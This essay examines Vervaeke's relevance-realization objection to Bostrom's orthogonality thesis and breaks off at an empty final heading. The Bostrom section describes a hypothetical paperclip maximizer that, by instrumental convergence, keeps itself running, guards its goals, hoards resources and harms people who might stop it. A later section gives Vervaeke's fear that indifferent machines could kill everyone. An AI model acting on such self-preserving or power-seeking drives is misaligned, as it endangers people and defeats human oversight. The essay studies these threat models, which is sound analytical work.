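# John Vervaeke's relevance-realization objection to the orthogonality thesis

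## The orthogonality thesis and the book "Mentoring the Machines"

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that an agent of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. So a machine could be better than every human at science, business and strategy, and use all of that ability to count grains of sand. Much of the worry about advanced AI starts from this thesis, because if it is true, high intelligence alone doesn't ensure that a machine will be kind.

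John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, has a theory of intelligence that seems to conflict with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He thinks that a fully general intelligence has to sort what matters from what doesn't, that only a system with something at stake for itself can do this, and that such a system also has to care about truth. If he is right, there may be goals that a fully general intelligence could not have, and the thesis would be false of the agents that worry people most. Vervaeke and the publisher Shawn Coyne presented his ideas about AI to a general audience in *Mentoring the Machines* (2023).

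### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Each point represents an agent with that much intelligence and that goal, and nearly all of these agents could exist, at least logically. The axes are "orthogonal", meaning that a position on one does not fix a position on the other. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeated the thesis almost unchanged and brought it to far more readers.

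Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The definition doesn't cover which ends are worth having. He chose it because this ability matters most for working out what a system will do.

Bostrom illustrates the definition with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan superbly and would therefore still count as intelligent. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, an agent could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

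This makes the thesis hard to attack. If a critic argues that a truly rational being would have decent goals, Bostrom can agree and reply that he was talking about intelligence. To succeed, an objection such as Vervaeke's has to show that skill at prediction and planning itself restricts an agent's goals.

The thesis also fits well with David Hume's view that people need a desire as well as beliefs to act. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact there is without acquiring a new motive. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or an agent could become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. He also allows for a system that has nothing we would recognize as beliefs or desires but still effectively pursues whatever goal its makers gave it.

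The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, and this takes some processing power. And an agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom thinks these exceptions don't obscure the main idea. That seems fair, since they concern minds too weak for their goals, or goals about the agent's own intelligence, and so offer little reassurance about a superintelligence with an odd goal.

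Bostrom's examples of odd goals are counting the sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. The last became famous as the paperclip maximizer. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about Bostrom, recounts a version in which the system's task is to improve a paperclip factory's output, and it can improve itself to do so. The machine is dangerous, even though it doesn't hate people, because of a second thesis of Bostrom's, instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal is, it can usually further that goal by staying in existence, keeping its goals as they are and acquiring resources. This could give it reason to harm people, who might try to stop it and whose bodies contain matter it could use. Even a modest goal may not make an agent safe. An agent whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then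 keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, as long as nothing else served its goal better.

### Possible or likely?

The thesis has two readings. The possibility reading is only that capable agents with arbitrary goals could exist. The likelihood reading is that the AI systems people build may well end up with goals unrelated to their intelligence.

Bostrom's arguments support the possibility reading. In a footnote, he restricts the thesis to what is logically possible and warns that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. He does make a claim about likelihood, almost in passing, when he says that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

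His colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote a longer defence, *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"). He sets those goals aside, along with goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

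Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong asks the reader to imagine an agent of that kind, with some goal G, designing a smaller agent that could exist in the real world and would pursue G. If the design could succeed, an efficient real-world agent with goal G is possible. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that for some G the design must fail, that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would also fail to build such an agent, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong considers these claims extraordinarily strong.

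A second argument for the thesis concerns systems people might build. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that does nothing except answer questions about the world accurately. If a merely human-level AI with goal G could query an oracle about what each possible action would lead to, and then pick the best one for G, the pair would behave as a superintelligence with goal G. So anyone who rejects the thesis also has to deny that such an oracle is possible. This is awkward for most critics, but less so for Vervaeke, who doubts that full intelligence can be separated from caring.

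Armstrong separates two ways in which the thesis could fail for the superintelligences people might build. "Convergence" would mean that they all end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" would mean only that there are large categories of goals they could not have. He thinks convergence very unlikely but admits that his arguments against incompleteness are weaker. Vervaeke's theory requires only incompleteness, so Armstrong's arguments are weaker against it. But Armstrong counts an agent as intelligent if it achieves its goals across varied situations, whatever its inner workings. A theory about the inner workings of intelligence therefore affects his thesis only if no other inner workings could get the same results.

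None of this is much evidence about which goals real systems will have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that people slide from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "an unfriendly AI is likely", and sometimes to the idea that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, while the two papers support only the first claim. In one small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small and too sensitive to phrasing to show how common the confusion is, but the complaint about the papers looks right. Armstrong himself writes that the thesis is relevant to AI designers mainly as a warning.

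The warning matters because people naturally make the inference it warns against. When Armstrong posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* online, he said it was aimed at the instinctive reply that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". Bostrom similarly says that nobody can simply assume a superintelligence will have the traits people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, concern for others and a lack of greed. The possibility reading is enough to support this point, because if a brilliant and indifferent agent could exist, we cannot tell whether an agent is indifferent just from knowing that it is brilliant.

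A critic could lower the estimate of danger without disputing the possibility reading, by arguing that the usual ways of building AI tend to produce decent goals. An argument from Vervaeke's theory is more ambitious. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* includes a scenario in which some key part of intelligence brings a motivation with it, and Vervaeke has a detailed account of what that part might be.

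### Vervaeke, Coyne and the book

Vervaeke came to AI from broader questions about the mind. In *The Meaning Crisis*, the podcaster Jesse Damiani lists Vervaeke's research subjects as intelligence, rationality, wisdom and meaning in life. Vervaeke belongs to the school of 4E cognitive science, which treats thinking as something the whole body does in an environment rather than as the manipulation of symbols in the head. In April 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, he published *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*, a 109-minute video essay on what such systems mean for science, philosophy and spiritual life.

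The book grew from that essay. Vervaeke said on Into the Impossible, the physicist Brian Keating's podcast, that Coyne contacted him almost immediately, told him the essay was important but too academic, and offered to make it accessible. Coyne supplies most of the narrative and metaphor, while Vervaeke keeps track of the argument and the science. The title comes from Vervaeke's comparison of AI to a child. He argues that people should bring up intelligent machines much as parents and teachers bring up children, in the hope that the machines come to hold good standards as their own.

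Coyne and Vervaeke planned to publish *Mentoring the Machines* as four short volumes from August to November 2023, with a complete edition in December. *Orientation* would introduce the problem, *Origins* would tell the history of AI, *Thresholds* would cover the stages by which machines might become conscious, rational and wise, and *Alignment* would make recommendations. *Orientation* came out on 30 July 2023, at 114 pages, and *Origins*, at 120 pages, is also on sale. The schedule then slipped, and in March 2024 Coyne was still working on the third part. The Open Library catalogue lists *Thresholds* under 2023, but its record dates from 18 July of that year, before the first part was out, so it reflects a plan, not a finished book. As of December 2026, only the first two parts seem to have appeared.

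The two missing parts matter most here because they were going to cover rationality and alignment. The talks are the better source on those subjects.

The objection to the orthogonality thesis is a reconstruction that draws on what the authors say about intelligence, caring and alignment. The publisher's description of *Orientation* mentions neither Bostrom nor the thesis. It is about who should steer AI, and it favours the "commons", roughly ordinary people acting together, over the market and the state. On the podcast, Keating brought up Bostrom and the paperclips, and Vervaeke replied with a point about embodiment and did not discuss the thesis.

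### The argument in four premises

Vervaeke starts from the premise that an agent's surroundings, memories and possible actions all contain far more than it could ever examine. An intelligent agent therefore ignores nearly all of it, and what deserves attention just seems obvious. Vervaeke calls this process relevance realization. The same process makes agents prone to self-deception, because they sometimes ignore what they needed to notice. In his view, human cultures have developed practices that help people catch these errors, and we call people wise when they become good at catching them.

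Vervaeke grounds caring in the body. He holds that a real cognitive agent must be autopoietic, or self-making, which means that it continually produces and maintains its own parts, as a living cell does, and so has real needs. Information matters to such a system because the system is looking after itself from moment to moment. He argues that only a system of this kind could come to care about what is true, good or beautiful. A machine that cares about nothing is constrained only by its programming, and he doubts that the programming would still constrain it once it could reorganize itself.

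This argument gives no reassurance about existing AI. According to the description of Vervaeke's lecture *What AI Can Never Be* (2025), large language models show forms of generalized intelligence but lack embodiment and caring. This creates some difficulty for the argument, because if a system can be fairly general without caring about anything, the "general intelligence" that requires caring must be something fuller than what these models have.

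The last step has the least support in Vervaeke's own words. He told Keating that if machines came to care about norms for themselves, this could solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to fit human values. But he also said that children come with no guarantees, and he was comparing the machines to children. A hope about good upbringing is weaker than a claim about which goals are possible. An objection to the orthogonality thesis needs the stronger claim, so the reconstruction includes it:

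1. General intelligence requires relevance realization.
2. Relevance realization requires caring, in the sense of having something at stake for oneself.
3. Correcting the errors that relevance realization produces requires caring about truth.
4. An agent that cares about truth in this way cannot have arbitrary goals.

The conclusion is that a general intelligence cannot have arbitrary goals, which contradicts the possibility reading. This requires one further assumption, that a general intelligence has to correct these errors. Without it, an agent could satisfy the first two premises, deceive itself about many things, and still make paperclips.

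## Relevance realization and why general intelligence is said to need it

The first premise, that general intelligence requires relevance realization, comes from the frame problem. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted machines to reason in formal logic about the effects of their actions. They found that they would have to specify everything an action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes. For example, a machine can't deduce that the walls stay the same color when it moves a cup unless it is given that information. Researchers have largely solved this technical problem, but philosophers took over the name for the broader problem of how a limited agent picks out what matters in a situation without first examining everything.

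The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with a story about robots. A robot needs a battery that is on a wagon with a live bomb. It pulls the wagon away without considering that the bomb will come too, and blows up. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the side effects of its actions, and it is still working them out when the bomb explodes. A third robot sorts side effects into relevant and irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the ones to ignore when the bomb explodes.

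Vervaeke retells this story in his lectures. In *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, a Vervaeke Foundation symposium talk, he calls the broader problem the core issue still facing artificial general intelligence and says language models haven't solved it.

### The chess calculation

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argued that the need to explain this ability runs through the whole of cognitive science. The usual illustration is chess. If a player has F possible moves at each turn and the game lasts D turns, there are F^D possible sequences of moves. In his lecture *Ep. 27 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis Problem Formulation*, Vervaeke uses averages of 30 moves and 60 turns, which gives

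30^60 ≈ 4.2 × 10^88 sequences.

An online glossary entry, Petersonsphere's *Combinatorial Explosion*, puts the number of electrons in the universe at about 10^79, so there would be roughly four billion sequences for every electron. The Spectator's *It's a knockout* gives a higher estimate, the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 figure of at least 10^120 possible games. The exact number doesn't matter much, because on either estimate there are too many for any brain or computer to get through.

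A player can't solve this by checking each sequence of moves and rejecting the bad ones, because that would mean searching the whole space. The brain's ability to do many things at once isn't enough either. Vervaeke puts the number of connections between brain cells at about 5 × 10^15, which is far too few even if each connection explored a different sequence. A good player therefore has to ignore nearly all sequences without inspecting them. Vervaeke adds that the best chess programs don't search the whole space either, so machines can evidently do some of this.

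The problem is worse outside chess, where an agent isn't given a list of legal moves, and it grows as the agent plans further ahead, because there is more to consider. This makes the first premise hard to reject, even on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence. An agent that plans well needs some way to ignore most things, and the dispute is about what that way has to be.

### Why a list of relevant features fails

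*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, explains why giving an agent a list of the features that matter fails. It compares relevance with evolutionary fitness. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Thick fur, for example, helps in the Arctic but harms in the desert. Similarly, nothing is relevant in every situation, and what is relevant depends on the agent as well as its surroundings. To a paramecium, a single-celled organism, water is like syrup, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the water's thickness but has to deal with how it flows.

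In the lecture *Relevance Realization Meets Dynamical Systems Theory*, Vervaeke concludes that there can't be a scientific theory of relevance. A science generalizes about things that have something in common, and relevant things have nothing in common except their relevance. There can still be a theory of how agents come to find things relevant, just as Darwin could explain how populations become fit without listing the traits that make animals fit.

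Vervaeke agrees that people use rules of thumb to limit what they consider. A chess player might concentrate on the centre of the board and castle the king, and so never look at most sequences of moves. But a rule of thumb works only on the right kind of problem, and an agent has to notice a problem's relevant features to recognize what kind it is. Jaeger and colleagues add that if an agent had to search for the best way to limit its search, the second search would need limits too, and so on without end.

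This regress arises only if the agent has to choose each limit by a further search, and a habit the agent already has can stop it. The 2024 paper itself says that bacteria get such habits from countless generations of trial and error. Training gives a neural network habits too. So the argument doesn't clearly rule out a machine that has learned what to ignore, though it does rule out one that works everything out by explicit search.

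### Opponent processing

The 2012 account explains relevance realization by opponent processing, in which an agent runs two processes with opposite biases that keep each other in check. Vervaeke's simplest example is bodily arousal. One branch of the nervous system is biased toward treating everything as a threat or an opportunity and speeds the body up, while another is biased toward treating everything as safe and slows it down. Neither bias is right in general, but their opposition keeps arousal roughly suited to the situation.

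Vervaeke thinks attention works like evolution, in which variation produces many options and natural selection eliminates most of them. Mind wandering brings up new things to attend to, and the effort to stay on task discards most of them. Behaviour involves a similar trade-off, since an animal has to both eat the food nearby and look for more elsewhere, and would starve if it did only one.

His most detailed example comes from statistics. A simple line drawn through scattered data points to predict new ones may miss a real pattern, while a line that bends to touch every point will pick up chance features of the sample. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, and no rule gives the right balance for every environment. Machine-learning engineers deal with this through what Vervaeke counts as opponent processing. They build powerful networks and then disrupt them, for instance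 by temporarily switching off half the network during training.

This mechanism doesn't require a living body, and engineers already use a version of it. It also doesn't explain where the agent's goals come from. Jaeger and colleagues see this as a weakness of the 2012 account, which assumes the agent has goals and stays within a computational picture of the mind. The argument for the second premise, that relevance realization requires caring, therefore depends mainly on their paper.

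### From relevance to caring

The argument starts from the premise, which is hard to dispute, that things are relevant only in relation to a goal. If an agent wanted nothing, no fact about its surroundings would matter more to it than any other.

Jaeger and colleagues then trace an agent's own goals to autopoiesis. A living cell makes its enzymes and other large molecules out of food, maintains the internal conditions in which those molecules work, and controls what passes through its membrane. Each of these activities depends on the other two, and if they stop, the cell dies. So a cell has at least one goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep making itself. A bacterium that swims toward sugar and away from poison treats some things as good for it and others as bad, though it isn't aware of anything. Jaeger and colleagues also think that real motivation requires fragility, because a system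 that couldn't die, or at least suffer damage, would have no reason to act.

They say a computer program gets its goals from outside and operates in a "small world", where programmers have already settled the inputs, possible actions and aims. Organisms live in a "large world" and have to turn a confusing situation into a definite problem before they can solve it. The authors conclude that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization, because relevance realization produces the definite problems that algorithms need. They compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system of mathematics leaves some truths unprovable.

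The comparison with Gödel is only an analogy. Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, while Jaeger and colleagues rely on a conjecture about organisms by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He held that no computation can completely describe a system whose working parts all produce one another. Even if Rosen was right, an incomplete description might be good enough. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can approximate relevance realization, and they don't show that prediction or planning depends on what the approximation leaves out.

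### Could a machine qualify?

The 2024 paper ends by saying that life is meaningful because living things care, and that no machine will ever understand this. Vervaeke sounded more open on Into the Impossible, where he told Keating that people could in principle build machines with the kinds of knowing that language models lack. He said an artificial general intelligence would have to be self-making, but wouldn't need our evolutionary history or brain architecture.

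The two positions are mostly compatible, because the paper uses "machine" to mean an algorithm and the hardware that runs it. An artificial system that produced and repaired its own parts, and fell apart if it stopped, wouldn't be a machine in that sense. Jaeger (2023) makes the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He argues that putting an algorithm in a robot doesn't make it an agent, and he predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

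This reconciliation creates a problem for the idea of mentoring machines, because the machines that could come to care don't exist yet. More training or a robot body wouldn't turn a chatbot into one, so someone would have to build a new kind of system.

### Does relevance require a goal of one's own?

Chess programs are hard to reconcile with the second premise. They beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, yet they have nothing at stake. Their programmers chose the goal of winning, and that goal is enough to determine which moves are worth considering.

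Jaeger and colleagues could answer that nothing is relevant to the program itself, only to the people who use it. That may be right about what "relevant to" means, but it doesn't show a difference in ability. Organisms, like programs, didn't choose their first goal. Where a goal came from doesn't affect whether the means to it work, and only the means count toward intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

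One can close the gap by definition. Jaeger includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" among the minimal features of general intelligence, along with reasoning, learning and common sense. By this definition, a system that gets its goals from outside can't be generally intelligent, however well it plans. But a system that planned better than people at everything would still be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, and just as dangerous.

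The argument depends on what "relevance realization" means. If it means the ability to pick out what matters for some goal, the first premise is very plausible, but the second is doubtful. If it means picking out what matters to oneself as a living thing, the second premise is nearly true by definition, but it is no longer obvious that planning well requires it. For both premises to be true on one meaning, systems with nothing at stake would have to run into a limit on what they can do, and whether they do is partly an empirical question. *Varieties of agency* (Gangopadhyay, Knappik and Puusepp, 2025), the introduction to the collection that contains the 2024 paper, describes another contribution, by Wong, that takes a similar view. Wong thinks that to decide whether AI systems are agents, we have to consider their behaviour as well as their internal organization, and warns against assumptions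 that prejudge the answer.

Even if the second premise is true, it only requires a general intelligence to have its own survival among its goals, but doesn't specify the others. People are self-making, and they have devoted their lives to pursuits as different as medicine and stamp collecting. Some sacrifice themselves, which Jaeger treats as an exception to the rule that organisms try to stay alive.

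Vervaeke told Keating that humans have repurposed the basic caring of a paramecium so that they now care about truth, goodness and beauty, much as they repurposed the tongue for speech. But repurposing could presumably lead a system to care about other things. The second premise doesn't exclude a self-making system that cares about paperclips, though such a system would be strange. At most, the premise excludes goals that leave no room for the agent's own survival. Any stronger restriction on goals has to come from the claims about truth.

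### AI systems without bodies

Current AI systems are a test of whether caring is necessary, because they don't make their own parts and have nothing obvious at stake. If they can pick out what matters across a wide range of situations, either they care in some unexpected way or the ability doesn't require caring.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models on a small version of the frame problem. The model plays a guide in a city and receives ten facts about it, including that there is an old café, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, a train delay, and a park full of mimosa flowers. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. Construction then closes the path near the café, and the visitor also wants to take a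 train to a museum afterwards, so the train delay now matters. The test was "zero-shot", meaning that the prompts included no worked examples.

Each model answered five times, and GPT-4o graded every answer out of 60 on criteria such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models scored about 28, and Microsoft's Phi-1 scored 0 every time.

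These scores are weak evidence. Oka had already reduced a city to ten facts, which is most of what solving the frame problem requires. GPT-4o also graded its own answers along with the other models' answers, and there were no human scores for comparison. The results do show that several models without bodies could change what they treated as relevant when the task changed.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test. It puts the player in small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that humans could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1%. At that point the test looked like good evidence for Vervaeke.

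By November it no longer did. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, Mowshowitz gives a standard score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The models had not become self-making in those eight months, so what they lacked in March probably wasn't a stake in their own survival. A defender of Vervaeke can still point to the gap between 70.3% and 100%, since people who adapt a set-up to a model may be doing part of the framing for it.

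Models do worse at open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. That last weakness is a failure to see what matters, which Vervaeke would expect in such loosely defined work. But we can't tell from one study whether the weakness is permanent or further training will remove it.

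A critic might also argue from the structure of human intelligence that language models lack the correlated abilities that people have. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists treat this pattern as the mark of general intelligence. The Vervaeke Foundation lists Spearman among the sources for *What AI Can Never Be*, a lecture in which Vervaeke has a chapter called "LLMs and the Illusion of Generalization".

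The limited evidence points the other way. Oka's 13 models also did a second task, reasoning about an imaginary object called a "kluben", and their average scores on the two tasks correlate at about 0.91. Much of this reflects the gap between large and tiny models, and the same model graded both tasks, so the figure may exaggerate the pattern. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which would be of little use if the scores didn't tend to rise together. However, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on that scale, yet Astra was 17 points behind on Epoch's own work, so benchmarks may correlate with one another and still miss something that matters in practice.

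### Borrowed relevance

Vervaeke can explain much of this success without giving up his theory. In the symposium talk, he said that language models are in many ways "parasitic" on the human ability to find things relevant. He didn't elaborate, but he presumably meant that the people who wrote the training text had already decided what was worth mentioning, so a model that learns to predict their writing will tend to mention the right things too. Its users also help by asking sensible questions and discarding bad answers.

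Oka's results give this some support. The 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 averaged 5.4 on the frame problem, while the same model with extra training in following instructions averaged 27.8. Human guidance seems to have helped a lot, although some of the difference arose because the model without the extra training sometimes gave no answer.

The best evidence against the reply would be success where human writing gives little help. AlphaZero is a partial example. In 2017 this DeepMind program learned chess using only the rules and games against itself, then beat one of the strongest existing programs. (Timothy Lillicrap, one of Vervaeke's co-authors in 2012, was on the team.) AlphaZero had to learn which moves deserved attention, but people supplied the rules and the aim. ARC-AGI-3 is a stricter test because the player has to discover both. It would be more convincing still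 if a system entered a field with little human writing and kept choosing questions that experts later recognized as the important ones. The trouble that Epoch's models had with key findings suggests that AI doesn't yet do this reliably.

Borrowing may also be less of a defect than "parasitic" implies. Children learn much of what matters from parents and teachers, which is the comparison behind *Mentoring the Machines*, and we still regard their judgement as their own when they grow up. The source of the ability may not matter to the orthogonality thesis. If a model can learn from human writing what is relevant to running a factory, it could use that knowledge to make as many paperclips as possible.

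## Why Vervaeke says a rational agent must care about truth

An agent that ignores nearly everything can be wrong about what is irrelevant, just as it can be wrong about the facts it does consider. Suppose a doctor has seen forty patients with flu this week and doesn't ask the forty-first, who also has a fever, whether she has been abroad. The habit that helps him get through so many patients also makes him miss her malaria, and he doesn't notice anything wrong because the question never occurred to him.

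Vervaeke uses "self-deception" to mean that people's own sense of what matters misleads them, not that they lie to themselves. In *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, he argues that we can manage this bias but not remove it, because we couldn't cope with the world if we stopped ignoring most of it. He thinks an insight is the realization that something we had dismissed matters after all.

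More intelligence doesn't obviously help an agent notice what it has missed. It makes the agent better at picking out what matters, but the agent relies on the same sense of relevance when it looks for what it overlooked. So Vervaeke treats rationality as a separate achievement, in which an agent reflects on the errors its own intelligence produces and corrects them. Much of his evidence comes from the psychologist Keith Stanovich.

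### How far intelligence and rationality come apart

Stanovich studies problems that clever people get wrong. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) describes a bat and a ball that cost £1.10 together, where the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, say that the ball costs 10 pence, when it costs 5. The arithmetic is easy, but people don't check the first answer that occurs to them.

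In another of their problems, a virus infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? Among 1,000 people, the test will pick out the one infected person and about 50 healthy ones, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%, though the most common answer is 95%.

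In *Ep. 41 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis What is Rationality?*, Vervaeke discusses the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's argument that it is unfair to call people irrational for such mistakes, because nobody has the time or memory to apply logic and probability theory to everything. Stanovich and his co-author Richard West replied that intelligence tests measure how well people cope with limited time and memory. If rationality were nothing more than that, intelligence scores would closely predict how well people do on the reasoning problems. Vervaeke puts the correlation at no more than 0.3, and concludes that intelligence is necessary for rationality but nowhere near sufficient.

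A correlation of 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the scores match perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so at a correlation of 0.3, intelligence accounts for 9% (0.3 × 0.3) of the differences between people in rationality. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for intelligence then has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for rationality, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

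The 0.3 figure fits the older research. Stanovich and West give a range of 0.20 to 0.35 for many problems in probability and scientific reasoning, and *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), which reports seven of their studies, found no correlation for many biases. But the participants were mostly university students. *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, an online post, notes that they came from roughly the upper half of people who take the SAT, the American college admission test. Studying such a narrow range of ability tends to make correlations look smaller, just as height would seem to matter less in basketball if you studied only professional players. Stanovich and West reply that the gap between intelligence and rationality remains substantial after they correct for this.

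The figure looks too low for rationality as a whole. In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a test of rational thinking, the CART, which has 20 parts and takes up to three hours. Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, pointed out that total CART scores correlated at 0.695 with scores on a short set of IQ-type tests, so the two share about 48% of their variation. He thought this undermined the claim that intelligence tests miss rationality. A shorter version of the CART had a correlation of 0.50, according to Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017).

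In an independent study, *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021), Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues gave 331 people four reasoning tests and ten tests of mental ability. Using a statistical method that reduces the effect of measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.54 between reasoning and mental ability, which means that each accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other.

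The correlation with intelligence also depends on the kind of rationality. In *Rationality Quotient* (2016), an interview with the blogger Jamie Hale, Stanovich said that the parts of the CART on probability and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence at about 0.50 or higher. The correlation is 0.38 for overconfidence and only 0.06 for willingness to wait for a larger sum of money. Avoiding myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours your own opinion, is the closest of these to what Vervaeke has in mind. Stanovich and West had called this bias virtually independent of intelligence in 2014, but on the CART the correlation was 0.38.

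So Vervaeke overstates the gap, but he is right that intelligence isn't sufficient. Even with a correlation of 0.695, about a quarter of the people in the top half for intelligence would be in the bottom half for rationality. The claim that intelligence is *necessary* is harder to support with these numbers. A weak correlation is hardly evidence that one thing requires another, and studies of university students can't show whether people with very little intelligence can be rational.

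### What caring about truth adds

Stanovich argues, and Vervaeke agrees, that rationality also takes knowledge, such as knowing how to work out the virus problem, and a style of thinking that the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls active open-mindedness. People with this style learn about common biases, look for them in their own thinking and try to counteract them. If they notice they have been collecting only evidence that supports their view, they look for evidence against it or ask a friend to. Baron warns that people can overdo this, since someone who questioned everything would never finish.

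Active open-mindedness takes a motive as well as an ability. Vervaeke says that the people most likely to develop it are those with a high "need for cognition", who seek out problems and enjoy working on them. He adds that a rational person values the process of reaching a belief as well as the belief itself. Someone who wants the truth, and not just an answer, has a reason to keep checking after an answer feels right.

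There is some evidence for this. According to Scattered Thoughts, people's self-ratings on an open-mindedness questionnaire predicted their results on many parts of the CART about as well as their SAT scores did, and predicted their total score better. But open-minded people may also be better educated or more studious, and Burgoyne and colleagues found that attention control explains part of the link between reasoning and intelligence. The questionnaire also didn't measure whether people value truth for its own sake, since a stockbroker could be very open-minded because mistakes cost him money.

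In his 2025 lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke calls relevance realization the "hidden engine" of intelligence and says the core of rationality is "caring about how you care". This suggests that an agent can care about things without being rational, and becomes rational when it also cares whether its concerns are leading it astray. He describes wisdom as aligning "multiple selves and temporal scales", presumably meaning conflicts like the one between what a smoker wants tonight and what the same person will want in thirty years.

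The lecture also separates rationality from reasonableness. The philosopher John Rawls used "rational" to mean pursuing your own ends effectively and "reasonable" to mean dealing fairly with other people. If Vervaeke means something similar, even on his view an agent could be rational without being fair.

"Caring about how you care" is a more demanding standard than the one Stanovich uses in his test, the CART. The test measures what he calls thin rationality, which is how well people form beliefs and pursue their goals, whatever the goals are. He left out whether the goals are any good because philosophers haven't settled that question. His correlations therefore can't show that rational people have better goals.

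### Intelligent, irrational and indifferent

Vervaeke applies the distinction to AI in his 2023 video essay, arguing that people are building machines that will be highly intelligent and highly irrational. Language models make things up and don't care that they do. He thinks that as such machines become more powerful, they might kill us all without intending to, because they are indifferent to us and everything else.

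This large concession comes close to Bostrom's own worry about the paperclip maximizer. Vervaeke's machine differs in that it doesn't really care about paperclips, but that difference wouldn't protect anyone in its way. If a machine can be intelligent enough to kill everyone without being rational, then a claim about what *rational* agents must care about gives us no reason to think we are safe from it.

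Vervaeke could still say that such a machine isn't intelligent in Bostrom's sense, which is much closer to what Stanovich calls rationality than to what an IQ test measures. A machine that constantly fooled itself would make bad predictions and bad plans. So a superintelligence would have to be good at correcting its own errors, which supports the assumption that the four-premise argument left out. If correcting errors requires caring about truth, even a superintelligent paperclip maker would have to care about truth.

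### The paperclip maker's audit

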